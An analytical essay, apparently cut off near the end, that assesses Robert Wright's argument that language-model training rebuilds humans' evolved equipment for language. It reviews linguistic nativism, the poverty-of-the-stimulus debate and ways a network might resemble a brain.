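# Whether Training a Neural Network Rebuilds the Equipment Evolution Gave Humans for Learning Language

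## The claim that training rebuilds evolved mental equipment

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on a very large collection of text. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on language models. The builders of these models give them no dictionary or grammar book, yet after some months of training the models produce fluent English. Children also become fluent without formal lessons, and from far less language. Many psychologists explain how quickly children learn by appealing to nativism, the view that humans are born with substantial structure for a given ability, which for language means structure that natural selection built into the brain.

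In *The God Test*, the American journalist Robert Wright (2026) argues that a language model acquires during training its own version of the equipment that children inherit for learning language. Training would then do the work of both evolution, which gave children the means to learn a language, and childhood, when they learn one. If he is right, engineers can build machines with human mental abilities without first understanding those abilities.

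### How a language model is built and trained

To process the sentence "John threw a ball for charity", software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding, which is thousands of numbers long in a large model. The embeddings are part of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. A large model has billions of weights, and they are random before training, so the embedding of "ball" is initially no more related to the embedding of "dance" than to that of "Tuesday".

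Most current language models use a design called the transformer (the T in GPT), which passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer performs an operation called attention, which scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to each token and mixes information from the high scorers into that token's list of numbers. A second operation then transforms each list separately. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "charity" can draw on "threw" and "ball", but the list for "ball" can't draw on "charity". The network uses the latest token's list to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

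Now suppose that the network has received "John threw a ball for" and that its vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens. With random weights it gives each of them a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. The next token in the text is "charity". The training software measures the error as

L = −ln p(charity),

where p(charity) is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. For 1 in 50,000 the error is about 10.8. It would be 2.3 for 1 in 10, and zero for certainty. The software then works out, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small distance the other way:

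new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w.

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. After one step, the network gives "charity" a very slightly higher probability in that position. In practice, the network makes a prediction at every token of the sentence, and each step averages the slopes over a large batch of texts. Pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, repeats this over the whole collection. The only target is the next token, and neither formula has a term for meaning or grammar.

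A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt to what is in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt explains a made-up word, the model can often use the word correctly. It doesn't retain what it learns this way in a new prompt.

### Describing the mind first and building it afterwards

Wright came to his argument through a mistake of his own. In 1983 he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who was promoting neural networks when they were out of fashion in the field. The interview was for an article published in *The Wilson Quarterly* in the winter of 1984. The article contrasted a "top down" approach to artificial intelligence, in which a machine manipulates symbols by formal rules, with a "bottom up" approach that used networks of simple connected units. To illustrate the networks, Wright described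 a model by the AI researcher Jerome Feldman, and the sentence about John and the ball was his example.

In Feldman's network, as Wright retells it, each sense of a word has its own node. "Throw" has one node for hurling and another for hosting, and "ball" has a node for the dance. When the network receives a sentence about throwing a ball for charity, the nodes compete. The hosting node is closely connected to the dance node, which is closely connected to the charity node, and these reinforce one another until that reading wins. Wright sees a similarity to modern language models at a very abstract level. But a person who already knew that "throw" has two senses had to create the two nodes and set the strength of their connections. Loading a dictionary into the machine would only have automated that step, since a dictionary also contains what people already understood about the words.

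Wright thought a step like this was unavoidable. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he reread the article and watched a 2018 lecture by Hinton. Hinton said that a system works much better when people put no linguistic knowledge into it, and that it ends up with plenty of that knowledge. In a transformer, gradient descent sets the connection strengths that Feldman would have set by hand.

Wright finds the same mistake in the founding document of artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956. The study would start from the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every part of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Wright takes this as a plan to describe the mind before building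 it, and he says language models came about in the opposite order. Engineers trained them without any such description, and interpretability researchers now study the finished networks to find out what happens inside them.

The proposal fits this reading only in part. McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which is the top-down picture. But they also listed "Neuron Nets" among their seven topics and asked how one might arrange hypothetical neurons to form concepts. Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, had already built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Their conjecture also covers learning as well as its results. Gradient descent is a precisely described way of learning, even though nobody described in advance the structure it produces in the weights. So the reversal Wright has in mind is real, but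 both the logic-based and neural-network programmes were under consideration in 1955. The logic-based programme was still the mainstream when Wright wrote his article. Hinton, in an interview with Yascha Mounk, dates the change to the beginning of this century, when neural networks suddenly began to work much better than logic.

### The four premises

Wright does not number the steps of his argument, but it rests on four premises:

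1. Children learn language readily because natural selection gave them equipment for it, including a system for representing the meanings of words.
2. A network starts training without that equipment.
3. A trained network has a functional counterpart of the equipment, meaning a structure that does the same job, whether or not it works in the same way.
4. The counterpart took shape by a kind of natural selection.

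He concludes that training compresses large stretches of human evolution into a few months, along with large stretches of a child's learning.

The premise about children makes two claims. The first, that the brain has some way of linking words to meanings, is safe, though Wright readily admits that nobody knows what it is. The second, that natural selection made equipment specifically for mastering language, is disputed, and he asserts it in this chapter without much argument. Wright's conclusion depends on this second claim. In *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Wright brought up the AI researcher Richard Sutton. He suspects, without being sure, that Sutton takes the mind for a blank slate and therefore regards training only as learning. Someone with that view could accept that trained networks represent meaning and still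 reject Wright's conclusion, because there would be no evolved equipment for training to rebuild.

Wright argues that a network starts without the equipment because, at the beginning of training, it has no information about what any string of symbols stands for. He grants that people invented the transformer and the idea of turning words into lists of numbers, though they did not choose the numbers. The reviewer in Finite Ape's *The God Test* thinks he concedes too little. The reviewer argues that language models did not miraculously discover meaning, because people designed them to do that, and that Wright credits training with what the architecture, the prediction objective and the research behind both contributed. The objection has some force, since engineers built in attention, which lets the network use one word to interpret another. But a transformer with random weights already has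 that ability and still has no representation of what "ball" means, so the design cannot supply all of the equipment, and the dispute is about how much it does supply.

Wright explains the functional counterpart with a map of animals. One axis measures how deadly an animal is, and the other measures how fast it is. He puts the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and to the tiger it is √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3. A language model has a similar map that nobody draws, with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright traces the idea to a small network from 1986. Hinton found that its units had come to separate female from male relatives, although he had never given it that distinction. Some psychologists think that the brain also stores meanings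 as positions in a space of many dimensions. Wright mentions this but does not rely on it, and claims only that the brain and the network perform the same function.

That caution makes the premise easy to defend but less useful as evidence. If any way of representing word meanings will do, then almost any system that handles language well has a functional counterpart of this part of the brain, regardless of how the system acquired it. The resemblance alone is little evidence about evolution, so Wright needs the premise about natural selection to connect the two.

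He calls the training of a language model "a kind of natural selection" and thinks that people overlook this because they speak of training as learning. He would still keep the word "learning", which he considers accurate but incomplete. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he described training as "at least as much a process of natural selection, of evolution, as of learning". He then qualified this, saying that networks recapitulate evolution "in a certain vague sense" and that "recapitulate" is a misleading word because the resulting mechanisms are not exactly the brain's. *LLM Language Learning as Evolution*, a paper in the journal *Nordlyd*, goes further and proposes abandoning the metaphor of learning altogether and treating training as a very fast Darwinian process. Gradient descent, as in the step for "charity", changes a single network in a calculated direction, with no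 population and no offspring, which is a difficulty for both versions of the claim.

The time spans in these comparisons are figures of speech, and none is based on a measurement of how much evolution a training run is equivalent to. Wright compares training to hundreds of thousands if not millions of years of evolution in the book and to "millions and millions" in the interview, while the *Nordlyd* paper compares it to thousands.

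### Inherited equipment and acquired knowledge

Labenz answered Wright with a puzzle that AI researchers often discuss. A language model needs trillions of tokens to learn what it knows, far more than a person encounters in a lifetime. One common explanation is that evolution has already built a good deal into people, and pretraining has to make up for the lack of it in a network. This would explain why networks need so much data without assuming that they are simply bad learners. The explanation fits Wright's argument well, and he immediately agreed with it.

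Children have their inherited equipment before their first word, and it lets them learn a first language quickly. If pretraining stands in for evolution, as Wright claims, it should likewise let a network learn a new language from little data. His example does not show this, because the network he describes represents the meanings of words in languages it has already learned from an enormous quantity of text.

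A network may use a language correctly, it may have a way to represent meaning, such as the map with thousands of dimensions, and it may be ready to learn a new language from little data, as a newborn child is. Evidence that a network has one of these properties is not by itself evidence that it has the others. An adult English speaker has a detailed representation of what "boot" and "shoe" mean, but she learned those meanings. A similar representation in a network could therefore correspond either to what she inherited or to what she learned.

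According to Wright, humans learn what the words in their local language mean, while evolution provides the system for representing those meanings. In a language model, he says, both develop during the same months of training. They are harder to separate there than in a child, who inherits genes and learns the rest from experience, because the same small adjustments to the same weights have to produce both the general system and the particular vocabulary. Telling them apart requires an experiment, such as teaching a trained network a new language and measuring how much text it needs compared with an untrained one. In-context learning offers another way to study the question, since whatever a model learns from a prompt while its weights are fixed must rely on abilities it already acquired in training.

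### From word meanings to other abilities

Wright extends the claim beyond language. In the interview he said that engineers can keep feeding networks other kinds of data, such as images, sound and smell, and that the networks will "reverse engineer" more of what the human mind does. In the book he goes further, saying it is not clear which brain functions could not, in principle, arise in neural networks this way. He told Fortune much the same, adding that he had not heard many AI researchers put it in quite those words (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*).

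Wright's best example, in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), an excerpt adapted from his book, is the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels, which psychologists call "theory of mind". He cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave classic tests of this ability to successive OpenAI models. GPT-3, released in 2020, answered 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 95%, though nobody had set out to build the ability in. Wright also asked ChatGPT what a student would feel on seeing a teacher humiliate a classmate whose girlfriend he was attracted to, and it answered schadenfreude.

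The test scores are good evidence that training can produce an ability nobody designed. They are weaker evidence that the model does what a person does when working out what someone else is thinking, because psychologists have published and discussed the classic tests for decades, and the training data may well include that text.

Wright's inference is also limited to abilities that help predict the training data. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the error on that data, so it favors representing word meanings, which makes words much easier to predict. Representing what people believe and want similarly helps predict stories and arguments. But next-token prediction puts hardly any pressure on a network to develop an ability that leaves little trace in text, such as keeping one's balance. To extend the inference to such an ability, one would have to find other data and another prediction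 task that can't be done well without it.

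## What humans are thought to be born with for learning language

Wright assumes that all children have "built-in cognitive equipment, crafted by natural selection, for mastering language". For this to be true, children must start with something they did not learn, it must serve language in particular, and natural selection must have produced it. Everyone who studies the subject accepts that humans start with something. A kitten that grows up in the same house as a baby hears much the same talk but never learns to speak. Researchers disagree about what the baby has that the kitten lacks, and whether it evolved for language.

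### Four meanings of "innate"

Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts a trait as innate to the extent that its features don't come from what the creature perceives and picks up in its surroundings. Such a trait may appear years after birth, as adult teeth do. When people call language innate, they may have any of four things in mind:

- Children have innate knowledge of grammar, that is, information about what human languages can and can't be like.
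- Children have an innate bias that is specific to language. They hold no information about languages, but the part of the mind that learns language favors some grammars over others.
- Children have an innate general learning ability, such as a talent for finding patterns, which they use for language and for much else.
- Children have innate concepts. They can already think about objects, animals and causes, and they learn which words go with which thoughts.

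Dupre counts people as nativists about language only if they believe in innate knowledge of grammar or an innate bias specific to language, since general learning and concepts serve other purposes too. Older accounts favored knowledge, while most recent ones favor some limit on how the language system can develop. Hardly anybody denies that humans are born with a general learning ability. Even Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who rejects language-specific equipment, assumes innate systems for recognizing patterns, understanding other people's minds and cooperating with them. The main alternative to Wright's premise is therefore that humans evolved a great deal of mental equipment but none of it for language, rather than the blank slate he suspects Sutton of believing in.

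### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for nativism about language comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. He argued that what children hear is too little to explain what they come to know. Dupre lays the argument out in steps:

1. Children come to know some fact about their language.
2. They hear a certain set of sentences, in certain situations.
3. They have general ways of learning, including statistical inference.
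4. Those ways of learning could not extract the fact from those sentences, so something innate must contribute.
5. The innate contribution is specific to language.

Without the last step the argument shows only that children bring something with them, which nobody disputes.

Chomsky's standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The man is tall" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front and gets "Is the man tall?" Linguists call "is" an auxiliary here, along with words like "can" and "has". A child who hears many simple questions could settle on either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary in the sentence or moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same result for a simple sentence because it has only one auxiliary.

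The rules produce different questions from "The man who is tall is in the room", which has a clause embedded in its subject. Moving the main auxiliary gives "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Moving the first one gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker accepts. A speaker can't find the right auxiliary by counting words, because the subject can be any length. The speaker has to divide the sentence into phrases, and Chomsky's general principle, structure dependence, is that grammatical rules always apply to phrases.

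Chomsky thought that a person could go through much of life without hearing a sentence that decides between the two rules. He also thought the first-auxiliary rule was simpler, since it requires only going through the words in order, so a general learner should choose it and make mistakes. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children aged 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months. Legate and Yang's *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (2002) reports that the children were given instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", and that none of them produced questions like "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", as a child using the first-auxiliary rule would.

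Legate and Yang add that the child has to exclude far more than one wrong rule. For example, simple questions also fit a rule to move whichever auxiliary stands at a prime-numbered position in the sentence. But any finite set of observations, linguistic or not, fits endless silly generalizations, so every learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. The prime-number example therefore shows that children have such a bias, but not that the bias is about grammar.

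The claim about simplicity is also open to doubt. Going through words in order is simplest for a learner that has only a string of words. If a child already groups "the man who is tall" together because she understands it as referring to one man, moving the auxiliary that comes after the group may be just as easy.

### What children actually hear

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, complained that linguists had asserted the poverty of the stimulus without measuring it. They found that writers conflate thirteen separate claims under that name, such as that children learn fast and that nobody corrects them. They thought a different claim made the strongest case for nativism, namely that children learn facts about their language although the sentences that would reveal those facts are too rare for them to hear. They tested this claim against four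 published examples and rejected all four. They concluded that linguists had yet to do the work of supporting nativism, not that it is false.

Pullum and Scholz pointed out that questions with "where" or "what" can also decide between the rules for forming questions. An adult talking to a girl named Nina asked, "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" The first-auxiliary rule would have moved "was" instead of "is". They estimated that sentences that decide between the rules make up at least 0.1% to 1% of what children hear.

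Legate and Yang then went through all the recordings of Nina, and those of a boy called Adam, and found far fewer:

| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions among them | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Yes/no questions that decide between the rules | 0 | 0 |
| "Where", "what" and similar questions that decide | 14 | 4 |
| Deciding questions as a share of all sentences | 0.03% | 0.02% |

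To judge how much evidence would be enough, Legate and Yang looked at how English-speaking children learn to stop leaving out the subjects of sentences, which happens at about the same age, around three. They took the evidence for this to be sentences with an empty "there", such as "There is a cat", because a language that lets speakers drop subjects doesn't need such a word. They found 140 of these in a sample of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2%. The deciding questions in Nina's recordings were about 40 times rarer, so Legate and Yang concluded that children could not have learned the question rule from them.

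Legate and Yang's comparison depends on children knowing the question rule by 3 years 2 months, the age of the youngest child in the experiment. But Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite the same experiment as showing that children apply the rule consistently from 4 years 7 months. Both ages could be right if the younger children made other kinds of mistakes. If the later age is right, children have seventeen more months of listening and could learn the rule from rarer evidence. Legate and Yang's own figures suggest how much age matters. French children master a rule about verb position at about a year and a half, and the sentences that reveal it make up about 7% of what they hear.

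Deciding questions are rare, but a child could still hear hundreds of them. Yang and colleagues put a child's experience between the ages of three and five at roughly 10 to 50 million words. If sentences average five words, 10 million words make two million sentences. About 540 of those would be deciding questions at the combined rate for Nina and Adam (18 in 66,871). Chomsky was right that the yes/no questions he had in mind are almost absent, but a child can learn from other questions too. Legate and Yang's side can reasonably reply that speech is full of slips and half-finished sentences, so a learner that took every rare pattern seriously would learn the errors too.

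Howard Lasnik and Jeffrey Lidz object that even plentiful examples would not be enough. Nina's dolly question shows that a speaker can move the main auxiliary, but not that she must. A child might conclude that any auxiliary will do. To rule that out she has to draw a conclusion from what people never say, and Bayesian models of learning show how she could. In these models

P(rule | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | rule) × P(rule),

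which means that a rule gains credibility in proportion to how strongly it predicted the sentences that the learner heard. Suppose that a strict rule allows one form of question, and a loose rule allows two forms equally often. Each time the child hears the form that both rules allow, the strict rule predicted it with probability 1 and the loose rule with probability 1/2. After ten such questions the evidence favors the strict rule by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Dupre describes a model by Amy Perfors and colleagues that learned in this way that English speakers can pass Alonzo the suitcase but can't "donate the museum the money". The calculation takes it for granted that the child notices these sentences and analyzes them correctly, which is a good deal to ask of a three-year-old.

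The question rule is therefore weaker evidence for language-specific equipment than its fame suggests. It's also only one case, and Dupre stresses that a critic has to answer all of them. For example, adults say "Selim will sell his car and his bike", and children learn to ask "What will Selim sell?", but English speakers agree that nobody can ask "What will Selim sell his car and?" Children seem to learn this restriction without anyone correcting them, and it's harder to think of anything outside language that resembles it. A general learner might still manage such cases in principle, since Yang and colleagues found that neural networks trained on 10 million words did better than chance on several of them, though they learned less efficiently than children.

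### From universal grammar to a single operation

Chomsky calls the innate, language-specific part of the mind universal grammar. In the 1960s he described a language acquisition device, which produces a grammar from the sentences a child hears. It analyzes each sentence, compares the analysis with the grammars that universal grammar permits, and uses a built-in measure to pick the best of those that fit. This version attributes a lot of innate knowledge to the child.

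By the 1980s Chomsky and others had replaced the search through grammars with a theory in which universal grammar consisted of principles, which hold in every language, and parameters, which the child sets like switches. One parameter determines whether a verb comes before or after its object. A child learning English hears a few sentences with the verb first and sets the parameter accordingly, while a child learning Japanese sets it the other way. Twenty two-way parameters would define 2²⁰ languages, a little over a million, and a child could learn any of them by making twenty choices.

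But the theory then has to explain how the panel of switches evolved. Language may be useful, but it's hard to see what advantage anyone's ancestors got from an unused switch for putting verbs last. Dupre describes this as a trade-off that every nativist theory faces, because it needs an evolutionary explanation for whatever the child doesn't have to learn. Since the 1990s Chomsky has gone to the other extreme. In his Minimalist Program, the only thing specific to language may be Merge, an operation that joins two expressions into a larger one, which can then be joined to others. Merge puts "tall" and "man" together, then adds "the", and so on up to a whole sentence. Concepts, hearing and the control of speech are all much older, and Merge connects them.

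Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that language is a biological adaptation. They reasoned that language is a complex ability that helps people communicate, and that gradual natural selection is how evolution produces complex, useful organs. Pinker's account fits Wright's premise best, because it makes the equipment innate, specific to language and a product of selection. Chomsky's later account fits it rather badly. He accepts that children have built-in equipment for language, but he and Robert Berwick deny that natural selection explains what is essential to human language. His account also includes very little equipment, and none of it is a system for representing the meanings of words.

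### Learning without equipment for language

In Tomasello's usage-based account, a child learning language needs to recognize patterns and guess what people intend, and she uses both abilities outside language too. She starts with whole utterances. When a parent says "go to mommy" and plainly wants her to go to her mother, she works out what the utterance is for. Later she does the same with "go to daddy", notices what the two have in common, and arrives at the pattern "go to X". By repeating this process, she reaches patterns as abstract as those in a grammar book.

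This suggests another answer to the puzzle about questions. A child has often heard strings like "the man who is tall", which pick out a person, but never "the man who tall", so she has no reason to break up the phrase. Tomasello would similarly treat Selim's car and bike as a unit that speakers prefer to keep whole. His critics reply that explaining everything speakers refuse to say requires more abstract structure than these looser patterns provide.

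There is experimental support for the general learning that such accounts need. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants a continuous stream of nonsense words, each three syllables long, with no pauses or stresses to mark where words began. The only clue was how well each syllable predicted the next, or

P(next syllable | this syllable) = count of the pair ÷ count of this syllable.

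This number is high inside a word and drops at the end of one, since many different words can follow. Afterwards the infants were more interested in new combinations of the same syllables than in the "words" from the stream, which means they had found the words. Finding where words begin is much easier than learning grammar, though, and Dupre regards how far this kind of learning can go as an open question.

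Another rival view is that adults have specialized equipment for language, but that it doesn't come from genes. *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* (Gerrans, 2023) reviews a book in which Heyes, a psychologist, argues for this view using the example of reading. Skilled readers have a dedicated brain circuit for turning letters into sounds. An expert who didn't know the circuit's history might well mistake it for an evolved organ. But children build it through ordinary associative learning, from lessons, and each literate generation passes it on to the next. If a society stopped reading, the circuit would disappear from its members' brains. Heyes thinks that language, imitation, and the ability to work out what others are thinking have a similar origin.

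Reading shows that culture can produce specialized equipment. Language differs from reading in that children learn to talk without lessons. Dupre cites research on the Kaluli people of Papua New Guinea, who think that infants understand nothing and don't address them as partners in conversation. Their children show no sign of learning to speak later or worse than other children.

Gerrans thinks Heyes also has to explain how children understand sentences such as "Ted did not order pasta or sushi". In English this means that Ted ordered neither. In Mandarin the equivalent sentence naturally means that there was at least one of the two he didn't order. Yet children learning Mandarin, Japanese, Russian and Turkish first understand such sentences in the English way, which they can't have copied from adults, because adults don't use them like that. Starting with the narrower meaning, "neither",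 is sensible because the child will eventually hear an adult say the sentence when Ted did order the sushi, and can correct herself. An English child who started with the broader meaning would never hear a counterexample, because that meaning is also true whenever Ted ordered neither dish. The finding is good evidence that children bring a preference with them. But starting with the narrower meaning would help any learner whom nobody corrects, so the preference may not be specific to language. It may not be universal either, since children learning Korean seemed to choose at random between two readings of a related kind of sentence.

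If Heyes is right about language, cultural change produced the equipment over thousands or tens of thousands of years, and biological evolution supplied only general abilities. A network trained on text would then receive much of that cultural inheritance directly from the people who wrote the text. This would change Wright's comparison with evolution considerably, because training would be closer to a child's education than to a repetition of human evolution.

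### Children with no language to copy

In the 1970s Susan Goldin-Meadow and Heidi Feldman studied deaf children in hearing families who could not learn the speech around them and had not been shown a sign language. The children invented their own systems of gestures, known as homesign. The researchers found that these systems had many of the same structural properties as ordinary languages. The children could not have copied these properties, because they had never perceived a language that had them.

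When such children come together, homesign can grow into a full language. Nicaraguan Sign Language began this way, and it has the characteristic features of other languages even though its first learners had no model for them. Similarly, children whose parents share only a pidgin, a simplified mixture of several languages, develop a creole within a generation, with embedded clauses and tense markings that the pidgin lacked.

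These cases are a serious problem for any account in which culture supplies the structure of language, including Heyes's. English has had a long time to adapt to its learners, but a homesign system is no older than the child who invented it. The cases are less helpful for choosing among the innate explanations. A child who invents a regular way to gesture about who gave what to whom might have an innate bias toward certain grammars, or she might just be expressing thoughts that already distinguish the giver, the gift and the recipient.

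### What words attach to

Wright's own example of evolved equipment is a system for representing the meanings of words. Most of the argument over universal grammar has little to do with this system. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said it was "pretty safe to say" that natural selection produced it. That claim is weaker than the one in his book, because natural selection could have produced the system long before anyone spoke.

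The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known case that concepts are innate. Suppose that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and checking it against experience. To learn what cats are, a child would have to guess that certain things are cats and see whether she was right. But she can't make that guess unless she already has the concept of a cat, so she can't have got the concept from testing the guess. Fodor concluded that our basic concepts must be innate. On this view, children learning English and Slovene start with the same concept and learn different words for it, "cat" and "mačka".

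Many philosophers find Fodor's conclusion hard to accept. Paul Churchland complained that people call concepts innate when they have no idea where concepts come from. Fodor's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. On Wright's map of animals, a rattlesnake is a position on two scales, speed and deadliness. A creature with those scales could learn about rattlesnakes without an innate rattlesnake concept. Fodor could reply that the scales must then be innate. But gradient descent adjusts numbers without formulating hypotheses, so it isn't the kind of learning his argument describes.

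Even if concepts are innate, they need not be for language, as a study of hearing shows. The sounds "da" and "ta" differ mainly in how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate, with a delay of about 30 milliseconds for "ta". This delay can vary continuously, but adults hear a sharp boundary between the two consonants. In 1971 Peter Eimas and colleagues tested infants aged one to four months on the similar pair "ba" and "pa". They repeated a sound until the infants lost interest, then changed it. The infants noticed when the change crossed the boundary between the consonants, but not when an equally large change stayed on one side.

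This looked like innate equipment for speech until 1975, when Patricia Kuhl and James Miller ran a similar experiment on chinchillas. They trained the animals to associate one syllable with an electric shock, then played them other syllables. The chinchillas divided the range of sounds in much the same place as people do. Chinchillas don't talk, so the boundary can't have evolved in them for language. Human speech probably uses a boundary that already existed in mammalian hearing.

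The same may be true of word meanings. Linguists who follow Chomsky's later work assume that conceptual representations are much older than language. A deer never learns a word, but it has good reason to distinguish a tiger from a scorpion, and it needs to keep track of properties such as speed and deadliness. Animals can even do part of what word learning requires. Rico, a border collie that had learned the names of some objects, could infer that an unfamiliar name belonged to an unfamiliar object, as children do.

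The equipment specific to language may lie in the connection between meaning and grammar. Lidz and colleagues tested this in 2003 with three-year-olds learning Kannada, a language of southern India. Kannada has a particle that always signals that somebody caused something to happen. The number of nouns that go with the verb is a less reliable signal. Children who followed the best evidence in what they heard would rely on the particle, but when the researchers asked them to act out sentences with toys, the children went by the number of nouns and ignored the particle. That is good evidence of a built-in expectation about how sentences express events, although it concerns how words combine and not how the mind represents what each word means.

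If the system for representing word meanings evolved for language, Wright's premise holds as written, and a network that acquires a counterpart has acquired part of what prepares a child to talk. If the system is older, natural selection still built it, but for finding food and avoiding tigers, and over a far longer period than the hundreds of thousands or millions of years in his book. A network with a good map of word meanings would then have a counterpart of something that dogs and deer also have in some form. Since those animals never learn to talk, the map alone can't be what makes a child ready to learn a language.

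## What counts as reverse-engineering a mind

In his book, Wright writes that a network can "reinvent" features of the brain through training, but he told Lichtenberg that it "will kind of reverse engineer the human mind". Someone who reinvents the clock has never seen one, while someone who reverse-engineers a clock starts with an existing one and works out how it runs. The words describe different ways of arriving at a second clock, but neither implies that the two clocks work the same way, since one may run on a pendulum and the other on a quartz crystal.

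### Task, procedure and machinery

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study anything that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that bring the system close to that solution. The implementation level covers the physical means of carrying out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models.

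Suppose the task is to put a pile of index cards in alphabetical order. One procedure is to pick up each card in turn and slot it into place among the cards already in order. Another is to sort two half-piles separately and then merge them. A person can carry out either procedure by hand. A computer can too, and the physical means could be Python code on a MacBook or C++ on a PC, the examples given in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI. Two sorters can share only the task, the task and the procedure, or the task, the procedure and the physical means.

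Wright makes a firm claim about the task, which is that a trained network has functional counterparts of the brain's equipment. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he went a little further and made a loose claim about procedure, calling the mechanisms "close enough" in many cases. He doesn't claim the machinery is the same.

Ku and colleagues describe a language model's task as predicting the next token. People did not evolve to do that, so Wright's claim makes sense only as a comparison of parts, not of whole systems. A car and a central heating system do different jobs, but each contains a pump that pushes water around a circuit. Similarly, predicting text and talking to one's family may both require something that connects "boot" with footwear. To find a functional counterpart, a researcher has to identify a smaller task of this kind and show that some part of the network performs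 it.

### Convergence, recovery and copying

If a network and a brain share a function or a procedure, the resemblance could have arisen in four ways. In convergence, two systems independently arrive at the same solution to a problem because it is a good one. In recovery, a system that learns from another's output comes to carry out the process that produced it. In copying, the system learns only the surface patterns of that output. Finally, designers can build the resemblance in. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives the example of image-processing networks, whose designers gave them a structure very similar to parts of the visual cortex. Such a resemblance is no evidence about what training can do.

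The octopus eye is a good example of convergence. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens that focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only a simple patch of these cells, so each lineage evolved the camera design separately. Human eyes have a blind spot because the nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in them, whereas octopus eyes have none because the fibers run behind the cells. Despite this difference, the shared design suggests that a lens is one of relatively few good ways to form an image. The two histories aren't completely independent, though, because both animals inherited light-sensitive proteins and some of the genes that control eye development.

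An airplane wing produces lift much as a gliding bird's wing does, although an airplane uses an engine to move forward and a bird flaps. The resemblance is partly a copy, because early designers studied birds. But they also tested their wings in the air, and a wing that merely looked like a bird's would not have flown. Pretraining lacks this kind of independent test because it checks a network's predictions only against more text.

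Pure copying is easiest to see in a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. In Millière and Buckner's description (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), a large team of researchers works out in advance a good answer to anything a questioner might type, and the machine looks the answers up. Its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so the machine is not intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to a fault in its linguistic behavior. On either view, the machine has no part that represents what "boot" means, so it would lack the functional counterpart that Wright needs.

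No real language model could be a complete table of this kind. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a network could still look up a lot. Millière and Buckner report that neural networks can memorize millions of randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule. They therefore propose assuming that a language model only retrieves text unless the evidence shows otherwise. They think the evidence does show otherwise, because models blend patterns from their training data into new text. Rothschild adds that a model avoids inference only if the prompt and reply occur as one sequence in its training data, and there isn't enough text in the world for that to happen generally.

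Copying doesn't require a table, either. Block describes a program, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in about two hundred lines, that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately.

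A network trained on a calculator's outputs, such as 27 + 58 = 85, is a closer parallel to a language model. If it only memorizes its training data, it will fail on new sums. It could instead learn to add, perhaps by carrying digits or by turning each number into a rotation and combining the rotations. Correct answers don't show which procedure it uses. They also don't show that it has learned anything about calculators, since an abacus would have given the same answers.

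Mistakes are more informative than correct answers. A cheap calculator that drops the digits it can't display gives 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3. If the network gives the same result, it must have learned that answer from the calculator, because arithmetic gives 1. It might have memorized only that result, but if it also gives 1.9999998 for 2 ÷ 3 × 3, which was not in its training data, it has recovered something about how the calculator works.

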